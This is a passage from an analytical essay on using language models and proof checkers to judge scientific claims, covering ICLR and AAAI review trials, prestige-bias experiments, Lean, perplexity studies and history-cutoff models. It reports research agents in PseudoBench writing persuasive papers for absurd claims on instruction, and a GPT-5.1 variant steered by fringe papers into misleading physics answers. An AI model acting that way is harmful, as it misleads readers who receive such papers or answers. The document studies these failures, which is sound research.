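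### Comments for referees at ICLR

Language models can at least read the argument, but the first large trial of their use in reviewing used them to improve referees' reports. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran the trial at ICLR 2025, which received 11,603 submissions, and described it in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025). They randomly chose about half of the reviews to receive private comments from a system built on the language model Claude.

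The system read the paper and the review, but not the referee's scores. It looked for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of the model drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed mistakes and quibbles, and a fifth put them in order. The comments had to pass automated tests before the referee saw them, and the referee could ignore them.

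Of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, referees revised 27 percent, compared with 9 percent in the control group. The groups are not perfectly comparable, because some of the reviews selected for comments were good enough to need none. Even if referees revised none of those, the rate for all selected reviews would still be 22 percent. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs, though Thakkar and colleagues had picked pairs in which the referee had followed most of the advice.

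The comments had no clear effect on verdicts. Average scores changed about equally in both groups. The conference accepted 32.3 percent of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

A specific objection is more useful than a vague one to a scientist defending an unorthodox paper, because the scientist can answer it with data. But the referees in Mahoney's experiment who disliked a result also rated its methods lower, so asking referees for more detail could make a biased verdict look better supported. The system seldom pointed out that a referee had misunderstood a paper, because it could do so only when it was certain and had a quotation as proof.

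### A machine review for every paper

AAAI, another large AI conference, went further in late 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the conference's system, which wrote a clearly labelled review of each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages, running code to check the mathematics and searching the web for earlier work. It gave no score or recommendation, and each paper also had at least two human reviews.

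In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the machine reviews higher than human ones for finding technical errors, but thought they made more technical errors and put more emphasis on minor points. The most common complaint in written comments was that the machine judged novelty and significance badly. Only 14 percent of the committee members who answered said the machine review had changed their view of a paper.

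People who answer an optional survey may not be typical, and they can like a review that is wrong. Biswas and colleagues therefore also planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system caught 64 percent of them, while a single request to the same model caught 43 percent. The full system found 76 percent of the correctness errors but only 45 percent of the errors concerning significance. These figures don't include false alarms, which matter a great deal to anyone with an unusual but correct paper.

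So the system was best at narrow questions that the paper's text could answer. Koehler found that human referees' beliefs mattered least on questions of this kind. The system was weaker at judging whether an idea is new and important, which bears on whether to pursue it. Neither conference tested whether its system had the same biases as human referees. AAAI used one system for every paper, so any blind spot would have affected them all.

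### Two days in October

The third kind of judge recently approved a result that contradicted what most specialists believed. The result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A typical condition is "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true." Trying every choice of values takes about 2*ⁿ* steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that for some constant *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. This conjecture is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

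Computer scientists widely believed this and used it to argue that many other problems are hard. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Lance Fortnow, had given his reasons for believing it in a note about two years earlier. His main reason was that many people had looked for a faster method and failed, which he admitted was not mathematical evidence. He published the note on the blog after the refutation, in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026).

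On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, found by its AI, that the hypothesis is false. The new method solves 3-SAT in a number of steps that grows roughly as

2^(*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*))

apart from a constant in the exponent. The factor multiplying *n* shrinks toward zero, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*. But it shrinks very slowly. Using logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constant, it is still 0.97 for a million variables, and reaches 0.13 only when *n* is 2^10,000. Nobody could have settled the question by timing programs on real problems.

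The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported the refutation as fact as soon as his students told him about it, and compared the run of AI results to an endless buffet. On 27 October the mathematician John D. Cook titled a post *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026). A day later Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". By 1 November Gasarch was suggesting a weaker hypothesis to replace it.

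OpenAI's release included a version of the proof that the proof checker Lean had verified, though for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. The Lean check was probably not the only reason for the speed, since by 28 October Anthropic had released its own proof and two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had posted simpler ones. Fortnow had been more cautious three weeks earlier, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, only some of them checked in Lean. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), he wrote of what they would mean "if they hold up". According to Quanta Magazine, a Lean check had also given mathematicians confidence in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof that September.

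### What Lean checks

To prove in Lean that 3 is odd, you must supply a whole number *k* for which 3 = 2*k* + 1. Lean accepts 1 but rejects 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. A long proof contains many such steps, and a small program called the kernel checks them all. Lean's creator, de Moura, stresses that users need to trust only this kernel, not him or whatever produced the proof. Several independent kernels exist, so users can compare their results.

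The kernel's verdict cannot depend on how many experts disagree or who wrote the proof. By Bayes' rule, a specialist's low prior hardly matters if false theorems almost never pass. Suppose the odds that a surprising theorem is true are 1 to 1,000, and one false theorem in a million gets through. Passing the check then raises the odds to 1,000 to 1.

The weak point is the translation into Lean, as Gasarch explains in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Someone may state the theorem wrongly, so that Lean verifies a different one. In *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, DeDeo and Duede (2026) argue that a formal proof must adequately represent the original. If one false theorem in 1,000 passed because of a mistranslation, the odds in the example would rise only to even. People therefore need to read the formal statement closely, even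 if they skip the proof.

Rute (2025) noticed in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that outsiders, some of them cranks, were turning to Lean to show that their proofs were correct. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* offers a "machine-verified" proof that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check. The proof depends on two axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Mintpath describes both as classical results with published proofs, but P versus NP is still open. Anyone assessing this proof has to check whether the axioms and definitions mean what Mintpath takes them to mean.

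Human referees have let through a claim of the same kind. *Frontiers of Computer Science* published a supposed proof that P ≠ NP, a statement most specialists believe. Allender and Williams (2025) object in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about every possible method of solving SAT, the general form of 3-SAT. Writing the proof in Lean would have required either proving that assumption or listing it openly as an axiom.

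Lean also can't determine whether a theorem is important. In *Our Days Are Numbered* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow expected proof checkers to give referees more time to decide which results deserve publication.

### Why geologists and doctors had no checker

A proof checker needs premises that everyone accepts, and the disputes over continental drift and ulcers were largely about the premises. A checker could have verified Jeffreys's calculation that the forces Wegener proposed were too weak, but determining whether solid rock flows over millions of years, as Holmes's theory required, took evidence from the Earth.

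No one can deduce from agreed axioms that a bacterium causes ulcers. A program could have checked the percentages in Marshall's trial, but not whether a culture was contaminated or whether Palmer had used the right stain. The closest thing doctors had to a proof checker was the relapse trial, which took a year or more and produced a difference in relapse rates rather than a proof.

A proof checker might have been more useful in the dispute over quasicrystals. To prove that Shechtman's pattern was impossible, a crystallographer would have needed both the theorem about periodic crystals and the mistaken premise that only periodic structures produce sharp spots. The crystallographer would have had to write that premise down. Lean would have accepted it as an axiom, but anyone reading the list of axioms could then have asked for its proof.

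## Experiments with language models as judges of scientific claims

Anyone who wants a machine's verdict on a claim such as whether bacteria cause ulcers has to ask a language model, because a proof checker can't settle it. The systems at ICLR and AAAI commented on papers or reviews but didn't score the papers. In experiments, researchers have asked models for scores and verdicts, then changed the author's university, the wording of the request or the supporting documents to see what difference it made.

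A model judging scientific claims can make two opposite errors. Deference is marking a claim down because its author is obscure or the idea is unfamiliar, whatever the evidence. Compliance is supporting a claim because of an instruction from the user or in a document the user supplied.

### The same paper from Harvard and from Bridgewater State

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) took ten recent papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and replaced the authors' names with 40 invented ones. They assigned each name in turn to Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities in the same states. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, judged every combination 50 times, both as an editor and as a specialist referee, producing about 400,000 responses.

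The model scored papers from the less prestigious universities about 1.0 percent lower on quality as editor and 0.6 percent lower as referee. As referee, it recommended rejecting 7.2 percent of them, compared with 6.7 percent overall, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Relative to men, women also did slightly worse at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, and this result remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

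These differences are tiny compared with the gap Huber found in how human referees treated a Nobel laureate and a junior researcher. But the two experiments aren't closely comparable. The ten papers had already passed review at a leading journal, so few were borderline, and a university is a weaker signal than a Nobel Prize. Also, no human referees judged the same ten papers.

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on 252 submissions to ICLR, half of which the conference had rejected. Each model rated every paper when it was attributed to each of eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones. Most of the ratings tied, but all nine models leaned toward the higher-ranked universities. On accepted papers, for example, GPT-4o-mini rated the paper higher with the higher-ranked university in 15.3 percent of comparisons and with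 the lower-ranked one in 6.2 percent.

Whole-number ratings can hide a small preference. Before a model prints a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible one. In an invented example, the probabilities of a 6 and a 7 are 70 and 30 percent for one university, and 60 and 40 percent for another. The model will print 6 both times, but its average rating rises from 6.3 to 6.4. Using averages like these, Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that the model Ministral 8B favoured the higher-ranked university in 68.6 percent of comparisons on accepted papers, although its printed ratings differed in fewer than 6 percent. That is good evidence of a consistent preference, but the percentages don't show how large it is.

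A long publication record had a clearer effect. Three of the models, including GPT-4o-mini, rated more than 40 percent of accepted papers higher when the supposed author had 100 papers in top venues than when the author had none, and rarely rated them lower. Some of the written reviews mentioned the author's university as a reason for the rating. In one, Gemini wrote that a University of Lagos affiliation "raises a flag for potential resource constraints".

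An author's university can be evidence about a laboratory's equipment, but a model may draw the wrong conclusions from it. Howell and colleagues had another OpenAI model generate careers for the same names. The model assigned permanent posts far more often to people at the prestigious universities, but in the United States such posts are more common at universities that do less research.

Removing names and affiliations doesn't always hide who wrote a paper, although it is easier with a machine than with a person who has met the author. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers from the text alone, apparently because its training data included earlier versions or press coverage, so Howell and colleagues had to reword the titles and abstracts. A model is more likely to recognise widely discussed work, so a well-known author could keep some of the advantage that anonymity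 is supposed to remove.

### Kind to weak papers, harder on disruptive ones

A model can undervalue a paper because its idea is unfamiliar, as well as because its author lacks prestige. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) asked nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to score papers from a collection of about 28,000 that already had public human reviews. When shown the full text, the models gave average scores between 7.6 and 9.0 out of 10, while the human scores mostly fell between 3 and 7.

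The models did worst on weak papers. Their scores were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that people had scored 3 or below, but by only about a point or less on those scored 7 or above. Their scores correlated with the human scores at no more than about 0.15. A judge that gives nearly every paper an 8 will look accurate on good papers even if it can't tell them from weak ones.

Some newer models rate papers less generously. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from two machine-learning conferences, and most models gave higher ratings than the human referees did. Llama-3.3-70B rated papers from ICLR 2025 about 1.8 points higher than the referees, but GPT-5.4 rated them about half a point lower. Akella and colleagues reduced the average error of one model, gpt-oss-120b, from 1.9 points to 1.1 by explaining how to use the rating scale and letting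 it reason for longer. Its scores fell, but its ranking of the papers agreed no better with the human ranking.

Akella and colleagues compared the scores with the disruption index for a smaller set of papers with citation records. Human referees and models both tended to give lower scores to more disruptive papers. The correlation was −0.09 for human referees and −0.21 for gpt-oss-120b, the model with the strongest negative correlation.

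This fits the pattern that Boudreau found among evaluators of grant proposals, but it is weak evidence of deference. A correlation of −0.21 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in scores, and a disruptive paper need not be right or contradict what specialists believe. The study's results on novelty are also slight evidence against deference, because most of the models' scores rose a little as novelty rose, while human scores fell.

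The scores from gpt-oss-120b also predicted citations after five years somewhat better than human scores did, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.14 respectively. But these papers had to be at least five years old to have such a count, so the model, unlike the original referees, could have learned from later texts which ones had succeeded.

### Improbable text

A language model can also judge a paper without giving an opinion of it. Since it works by predicting text, it can measure how surprising a paper's wording is. The usual measure is perplexity. If an abstract has *t* words or parts of words, and the model gives each one a probability *pᵢ* based on everything before it, then

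perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) Σ log *pᵢ*)

If the model assigned every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Higher values mean that the text was harder for the model to predict.

*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) calculated perplexity for the abstracts of more than two million papers. It used five open models and only papers published after each model's training data ended, so no model could have memorised the text. Eleven scientists from various fields nominated papers they considered surprising or unsurprising, and the surprising ones had higher perplexity on average.

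Papers that language models scored as improbable (those with high perplexity) got less consistent treatment. Among 8,005 conference papers, referees were generally less confident about those with high perplexity and used more words like "perhaps" and "might". The gap between a paper's highest and lowest scores also grew with perplexity, although this trend was statistically clear for only two of the four models tested. Improbable papers were overrepresented in the journals with the highest and lowest citation rates. In a separate set of 297,101 journal papers, they were more likely to have had either a very slow or a very fast review.

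Zhang and Evans also connect perplexity with disruptive importance, but they report no disruption index and counted citations only for papers that had appeared since 2023. Early citations rose with perplexity up to a point and then fell sharply. Improbable papers drew a larger share of their citations from other fields, which Zhang and Evans take as a sign of lasting influence. That is plausible, but the papers are too new for anyone to check it.

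Their figures for one model, Llama-3-8B, also show why surprise is not enough:

| Group of papers | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nominated as surprising by scientists | 13.2 |
| Linked to *Nature*'s ten people who shaped science in 2024 | 12.3 |
| *Chemical & Engineering News*' fascinating findings of 2024 | 12.2 |
| Retracted research articles | 12.1 |
| *Physics World*'s top ten breakthroughs of 2024 | 11.0 |
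| All research articles | 9.2 |
| Review articles | 9.0 |

The retracted papers had about the same perplexity as the celebrated ones. High perplexity therefore suggests that a paper is unusual, but it barely changes the odds that the paper is a breakthrough rather than a future retraction, because the likelihood ratio between those outcomes is close to 1.

The reason is that perplexity measures how far a text is from the model's training data, and wrong claims can differ from the literature as easily as correct ones. To a model trained only on medical texts from before 1980, "bacteria cause ulcers" would be improbable, but so would "moonlight causes ulcers". An abstract with its words in random order would be more improbable than either. Few such texts appear in the table because every paper in it was published.

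Unusual wording could also raise perplexity when the idea is ordinary. Zhang and Evans tested this by replacing up to about ten words in an abstract with synonyms, which changed the perplexity by less than half a standard deviation. Perplexity therefore didn't depend on a few rare words, but the sentences kept their original structure, so an unusual writing style could still raise it. Ginsparg treats unusual text as a warning sign at arXiv, but Zhang and Evans see promise in it. Both can be right because Ginsparg's filter screens everything people submit, while Zhang and Evans mostly studied papers that had survived review.

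They also found that papers funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency, tended to have high perplexity, while those funded by the National Institutes of Health tended to have low perplexity. They conclude that defence agencies are good at recognising major discoveries early. The data show that these agencies fund unusual work, but not that the work turned out well.

Perplexity could still help an editor decide which papers need more attention. If referees are more likely to disagree about a high-perplexity paper, one negative report is a weaker reason to reject it, and the editor could ask for a report from another referee.

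### Picking the better proposal

Researchers decide whether to pursue an idea before there are results to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers had discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only judgements they felt strongly about. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77 percent of the time.

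With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40 and 60 percent in 19 tests out of 20, so the model's result is at the edge of what luck would usually produce.

The benchmark measures agreement with researchers, since the answer key doesn't record which proposals led to good research. If the researchers undervalued an unorthodox proposal, a model that rated it correctly would lose a point.

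In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate 300 papers from physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance. The correct score for each paper was a weighted sum of seven measures taken from publication records. Citations counted for 29.5 percent, the journal's standing for 15.3 percent, the number of authors and countries involved for 10.1 percent, and disruptiveness for only 8.9 percent.

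Their sample record shows the effect of these weights. A 1998 paper on cooling trapped atoms scored 79 out of 100 for disruptiveness but 46 overall, below the average of 53, partly because its small team earned it only 14 points for collaboration. By this standard, a model has good taste if it rates highly the well-cited papers by large international teams in leading journals, so training a machine judge to match these scores would teach it to defer to those markers of status.

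Most models did better when they could look up a paper's citations, journal and authors. Qwen-3.8-max went from 28 to 52 out of 100 and Claude Fable 5 from 28 to 47. But the answer key consists largely of the same information, so the lookups supply much of the answer. On conceptual innovation, semantic novelty and disruptiveness, the models' ratings had a near-zero correlation with the key, with or without the lookups. Because no human experts rated the papers, the benchmark can't show whether the models are bad at judging novelty or the key measures it badly.

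### Two hundred hopeless claims

The benchmarks on research taste test a model's own assessments, but users often want something else, such as help in making a case. Research agents plan work, run code and write papers with little supervision. *PseudoBench* (2026) tests how far they will go to help a user with a hopeless claim.

The claims came from Wikipedia's pages on pseudoscience and from a Chinese forum for amateur theories. The researchers narrowed 8,484 items to 200 of the most absurd, including a design for a perpetual motion machine. Each of seven agents received a claim, its supposed evidence, and an instruction to carry out a research project supporting the claim. Six agents ran on GPT-5.4 and one on Claude Opus 4.7. They took an average of between three and a half and fourteen minutes to finish a paper.

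Outright refusals were rare, at most 4 percent for any agent. The best "resistance" score was 27.4 percent, but this does not mean that the agent resisted 27.4 percent of the claims. A language model marked each paper for quality, faithfulness to the claim and persuasiveness. The benchmark averages these three marks into a hazard score and subtracts it from 100:

100 − (84.8 + 70.9 + 62.0)/3 = 27.4

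A badly written paper raises the resistance score even if it fully supports the claim. A well-written paper that refuted the claim might get 90 for quality and zero for the other two marks, giving a resistance score of only 70. The agent that scored 27.4 openly refused 3 percent of the tasks and rejected or heavily corrected the claim in 13 percent of the papers it wrote.

The instruction also accounted for much of the result. When the researchers repeated the test on one agent, Codex, with a neutral request instead of one to support the claim, the share of papers that rejected or heavily corrected the claim rose from 7 to 48.5 percent. They count the other 51.5 percent as supporting pseudoscience. This is somewhat too harsh, because a paper counted as a rejection only if it got the lowest mark for preserving the claim, so some of the rest may have weakened it. Even so, an agent that is free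 to disagree should reject nearly all of these claims.

An agent that writes a paper on perpetual motion because it was told to might still call the idea false if asked for its opinion, just as a lawyer can write a good brief without thinking the client is right. The danger is that the paper will reach other people, or another machine judge, without the instruction that produced it.

Agents preserved claims about physics, engineering and the Earth more faithfully than mystical or mathematical ones. The researchers suggest that the first three fields offer formulas and experimental language to imitate, while an agent can often check a mathematical claim directly. The difference matters for heterodox claims because they usually resemble ordinary science more than mysticism. But *PseudoBench* deliberately leaves out frontier hypotheses and real scientific controversies, so it can't show whether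 an agent that resisted perpetual motion would also have dismissed Wegener.

### What physicists learn by talking

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that experts learn which claims to dismiss in a way that language models can't. No scientist can check everything a claim depends on, so scientists rely on knowing whom to trust. They learn this, and get a sense of which papers to ignore, over years of conversation with colleagues. Language models learn only from written text, which includes the papers that experts never mention because they don't think them worth answering.

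The two physicists in the group chose ten papers on each of two subjects from viXra, a server for "alternative" science. Their colleagues loaded each set into a customised version of ChatGPT running GPT-5.1. They told it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Selecting the papers took about ten hours per subject, and nobody had to retrain the model.

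One subject was the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Nobody knows why it has that value. When asked whether it is connected with the golden ratio, the standard GPT-5.1 called the resemblance a coincidence, while the altered version described a connection. On six questions about gravitational waves, the physicists gave the standard version an average of 7.9 out of 10 and the altered version 1.4. The altered version agreed that detectors had recorded real signals but denied that the signals were ripples in spacetime.

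This shows that a few documents and a short instruction can turn a reliable source into a misleading one, and that a user might not notice. It is poor evidence for the argument that learning what a field accepts requires conversation with its scientists. The altered model ignored mainstream physics because it was instructed to. The unaltered model had never talked to a physicist either, and it still gave largely mainstream answers. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of mainstream science in technical writing on the internet, but that means text is often enough to learn what a field accepts.

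In another trial, which bears more directly on their argument, they asked several models to write up a supposed detection by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star can't be much heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected a system containing such a heavy black hole, which someone who worked with the instrument would probably have known. But LIGO's limits follow from physics and engineering that a person could write down, and because the models were asked to write a paper, some may have complied without checking.

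The history of disputed claims gives Collins some support. Only the people in the room knew what Langmuir had learned about Barnes's counts by using a stopwatch. Knowledge of that kind may never be published, in which case no one can learn it by reading.

Conversation can also teach experts to ignore the wrong things. Gastroenterologists in 1980 had learned from one another that bacteria could not live in the stomach. A model trained on all their informal conversations would have imitated a gastroenterologist better, and would probably have dismissed Marshall faster. The knowledge Collins describes would help a machine judge reject fringe papers but not notice when the experts were wrong.

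### Deference and compliance

A test that contains only wrong claims cannot tell good judgement from blanket rejection. Consider three invented judges:

| Judge | Accepts right heterodox claims | Accepts wrong heterodox claims | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Compliant | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Follows the evidence | 60% | 6% | 10 |

The deferential judge would score highest on a test like *PseudoBench*, which has only wrong claims, with 95 percent correct to the useful judge's 94. The compliant judge would score highest on a test made up only of vindicated claims, with 90 percent. Only the useful judge's verdicts help distinguish vindicated claims from wrong ones, and only a test with both kinds of claim would show this.

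None of these studies measures both errors on heterodox claims known to be right or wrong:

| Study | Evidence on deference | Evidence on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Howell and colleagues; Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Identical papers under different names | None |
| Akella and colleagues | Lower scores for disruptive papers | Inflated scores for weak papers, though nobody asked for praise |
| *PseudoBench* | None | The same claims under supportive and neutral requests |
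| Collins and colleagues | Mainstream answers to questions that are mostly settled | The same questions with and without instructions to trust fringe papers |

Akella's study comes closest to covering both sides, because the same models overrated weak papers and gave lower scores to disruptive ones. But disruptive papers are not necessarily correct, and a model can overrate papers without yielding to anyone. Zhang and Evans included both celebrated and retracted papers, but measured how improbable the text was rather than asking for a verdict.

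The two errors can also occur in one model. Without steering, GPT-5.1 gave the majority view on the fine-structure constant, but it gave the fringe view when its instructions favoured it. Reducing one error can therefore increase the other. Training a model to refuse strange claims will improve its score on *PseudoBench*, but may also make it reject a correct claim that seems strange, as Marshall's did. Training it to be more open to unconventional ideas could have the opposite effect.

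A better experiment would give a model heterodox claims, some right and some wrong, each with the evidence available at the time. It would present each claim with a neutral request, with a request to support it and with a request to attack it, and would attribute each version once to a famous university and once to an obscure one. The verdict should change when the evidence changes and stay the same otherwise. Wrong claims are easy to find, but most of the right ones have to come from history, and unless the experimenter disguises them, the model may answer from training data that records how the disputes ended.

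## Tests that keep hindsight out

Experimenters have tried four ways to stop a model from using its knowledge of how a dispute ended. They disguise the dispute, train a model only on old text, tell a modern model to answer as someone from the past would, or ask about results that don't exist yet.

### Disguised disputes

An experimenter can turn a historical dispute into a blinded episode by changing the names and other identifying details, so that a model has to judge the dispute rather than recall it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a paper about automated discovery systems, reports a small experiment of this kind with a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model. The experiment used five episodes, three from history and two that the researchers invented. In each one, the model saw two rival explanations and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the known facts. In the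 historical episodes that explanation also won, so the task was close to picking the right side, but not identical.

Each episode came in three versions. The "named" version used the real terms. The "blind" version replaced every term but kept the figures for how well each explanation fitted the data, and the "bare" version also removed those figures. The model answered each version 12 times, with the two explanations in random order, so guessing would score about 50 percent.

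| Episode | Named | Blind | Bare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The paper concludes that on these episodes the model behaved as though it was recalling the answer, and the quasicrystal result fits that conclusion. The disguise failed for relativity because the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) makes the theory recognizable even with different letters.

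The invented episodes weaken this conclusion. No textbook records how they ended, yet accuracy on them fell from 83 to 25 percent when the names changed. Renaming seems to have hurt the model's reasoning as well as its memory, perhaps because an argument about meaningless labels is harder to follow than one about crystals. Some of the fall on quasicrystals may have the same cause. A better disguise would keep the argument readable by moving the dispute to a different but meaningful setting.

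Hiding the date may not be enough either. In *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026), six language models read German texts written over several centuries and estimated how warm the weather had been. All six overestimated the warmth, by an amount that varied with the era, and the bias remained when the researchers removed clues to the date. The models may have judged old winters by modern ones, although the meaning of a phrase like "mild winter" could also have changed. Similarly, a model might fail to recognise a disguised version of Wegener's case but still find moving continents more plausible than a geologist did in 1926.

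Experimenters can also leave the data unchanged and hide only the published conclusion. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) gives research agents the raw data from 40 studies and a neutral goal, and limits them to literature from before each study came out. It offers "protocol-level blindness, not absolute contamination freedom", because the underlying model may have been trained on the studies. Four agents built on one model scored about 35 of 45 points for evidence that others could check, but only about 2 of 15 for testing controls and almost none of the 10 for confirming a result on other data. This weakness is worrying because the scientists behind the right claims had usually been quicker to test the ordinary explanation. But these agents were doing research, and a machine judge might still notice a missing control in someone else's paper.

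### Models that have read only old text

A history model is a language model trained from scratch only on text from before a historical cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98 percent of the text came from books in Harvard's library. Papers from the Royal Society supplied 70 million tokens, or 0.13 percent. Some of the books were scientific, but the training text included very few of the papers in which scientists argued with one another.

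A newly trained model only continues text, so its developers have to teach it to answer questions. Modern examples would bring in modern ideas, so Luo and colleagues built every sample answer from the words of a passage published before the cutoff, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They chose that cutoff because later works are still under copyright in the United States. They then taught it to answer questions with material from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but later used Claude to rate its answers and trained it towards higher ratings. They acknowledge that this makes its behaviour less true to the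 period. After this training, a smaller version wrote in listicles.

Both models reason poorly by current standards. On the harder part of a school science test, where guessing scores about 25 percent, TypewriterLM got 27.9 percent and Talkie 35.6, compared with 51.6 for Qwen3-4B, a small modern model. Unfamiliar language may explain some of the gap. When Luo and colleagues rewrote questions from a common-sense test in older prose, TypewriterLM improved from 36 to 40 percent and Qwen3-4B fell from 66 to 54. Errors in scanned text also hurt performance. Levine and colleagues found that a model learns only 30 percent as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions of old books as from human ones, though simple cleaning raises this to 70 percent.

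If a model this weak rejected continental drift, it might only have failed to follow the argument. Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin" with the same design as Talkie but trained on text from the web. To check for this problem, an experimenter could give both models the same evidence about drift and some unrelated reasoning problems. If they did equally well on the reasoning problems but only the twin favoured drift, hindsight would be the most likely reason.

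### How much of the future leaks in

Collections of old text also contain newer text, such as a modern introduction to an old book. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaked answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes in long-running series. The library's records gave the year each series began, so later volumes passed the filter. Levine and colleagues filtered their text with a program that looked for anachronistic phrases, but Talkie can still produce some details of the Second World War and the United Nations.

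Luo and colleagues checked for leakage with a measure of surprise similar to perplexity, which Levine and colleagues had used to study how well Talkie anticipates later events. If a model gives a sentence the probability *p*, then

surprise = −log₂ *p* / (length of the sentence in bytes)

A 100-byte sentence with a probability of 2^(−120) scores 1.2 bits per byte, and less probable sentences of the same length score higher. Sentences about events after a history model's cutoff should score higher than sentences about earlier events, and on average they do, while a modern model's scores stay roughly level across the centuries. But the average can easily show this pattern even if a little later information leaked into the history model's training data.

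Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. Under their lenient marking, an answer had to add something correct to the description in the question. Talkie's answers did so for 53.3 percent of events before its cutoff and 0.9 percent of those after it. For a version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20.3 and 0.6 percent.

TypewriterLM recalls only 20.3 percent of events from before its cutoff, so its 0.6 percent recall of later events understates how many leaked into its training text. If it recalls leaked events as often as ordinary ones, its training text covered roughly 3 percent of later events (0.6/20.3). The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and so is harder to recall. Before testing a history model on continental drift, an experimenter should ask it directly about sea-floor spreading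 and plate tectonics.

### Which disputes the cutoffs reach

Talkie is well suited to a test on continental drift. By the end of 1930, English readers had Wegener's book, the New York symposium volume and du Toit's comparison of the two continents, but most geologists did not accept drift until more than 30 years later. Newspapers also covered the dispute. *Do Continents Drift*, a 1925 report, describes J. W. Gregory's proposal to measure longitudes with wireless time signals, which he thought would settle the question within a few years. Holmes did not publish his full theory until 1931, but an experimenter could include it in the prompt.

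Childbed fever is harder to test, although there is plenty of text from the period. TypewriterLM's cutoff is 1913, decades after doctors had accepted that infection causes the disease, so its training text may well include the accepted answer. Among the models that Luo and colleagues tested, the one with the earliest cutoff, 1875, was trained on London texts. It answered none of the questions about past events correctly under their strict marking. A fair test of the evidence in 1850 would need a new model with a cutoff around that year, and its training text should include German, since much of the argument took place in German.

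N-rays and the heat of radium would make a better first experiment. Physicists reported both in 1903, but only radium's heat was real. GPT-1900, a 3-billion-parameter model, was trained on text from before 1900, which should mention neither. The training text for GPT-1905, a related model with a later cutoff, may include Wood's letter exposing N-rays, but that model could be tested on special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905.

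No existing model seems to have the right training cutoff for testing the cases of ulcers, prions, quasicrystals, polywater or cold fusion. Luo and colleagues list small models with cutoffs as late as 1963 and others with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, but none in between, and copyright makes that gap hard to fill.

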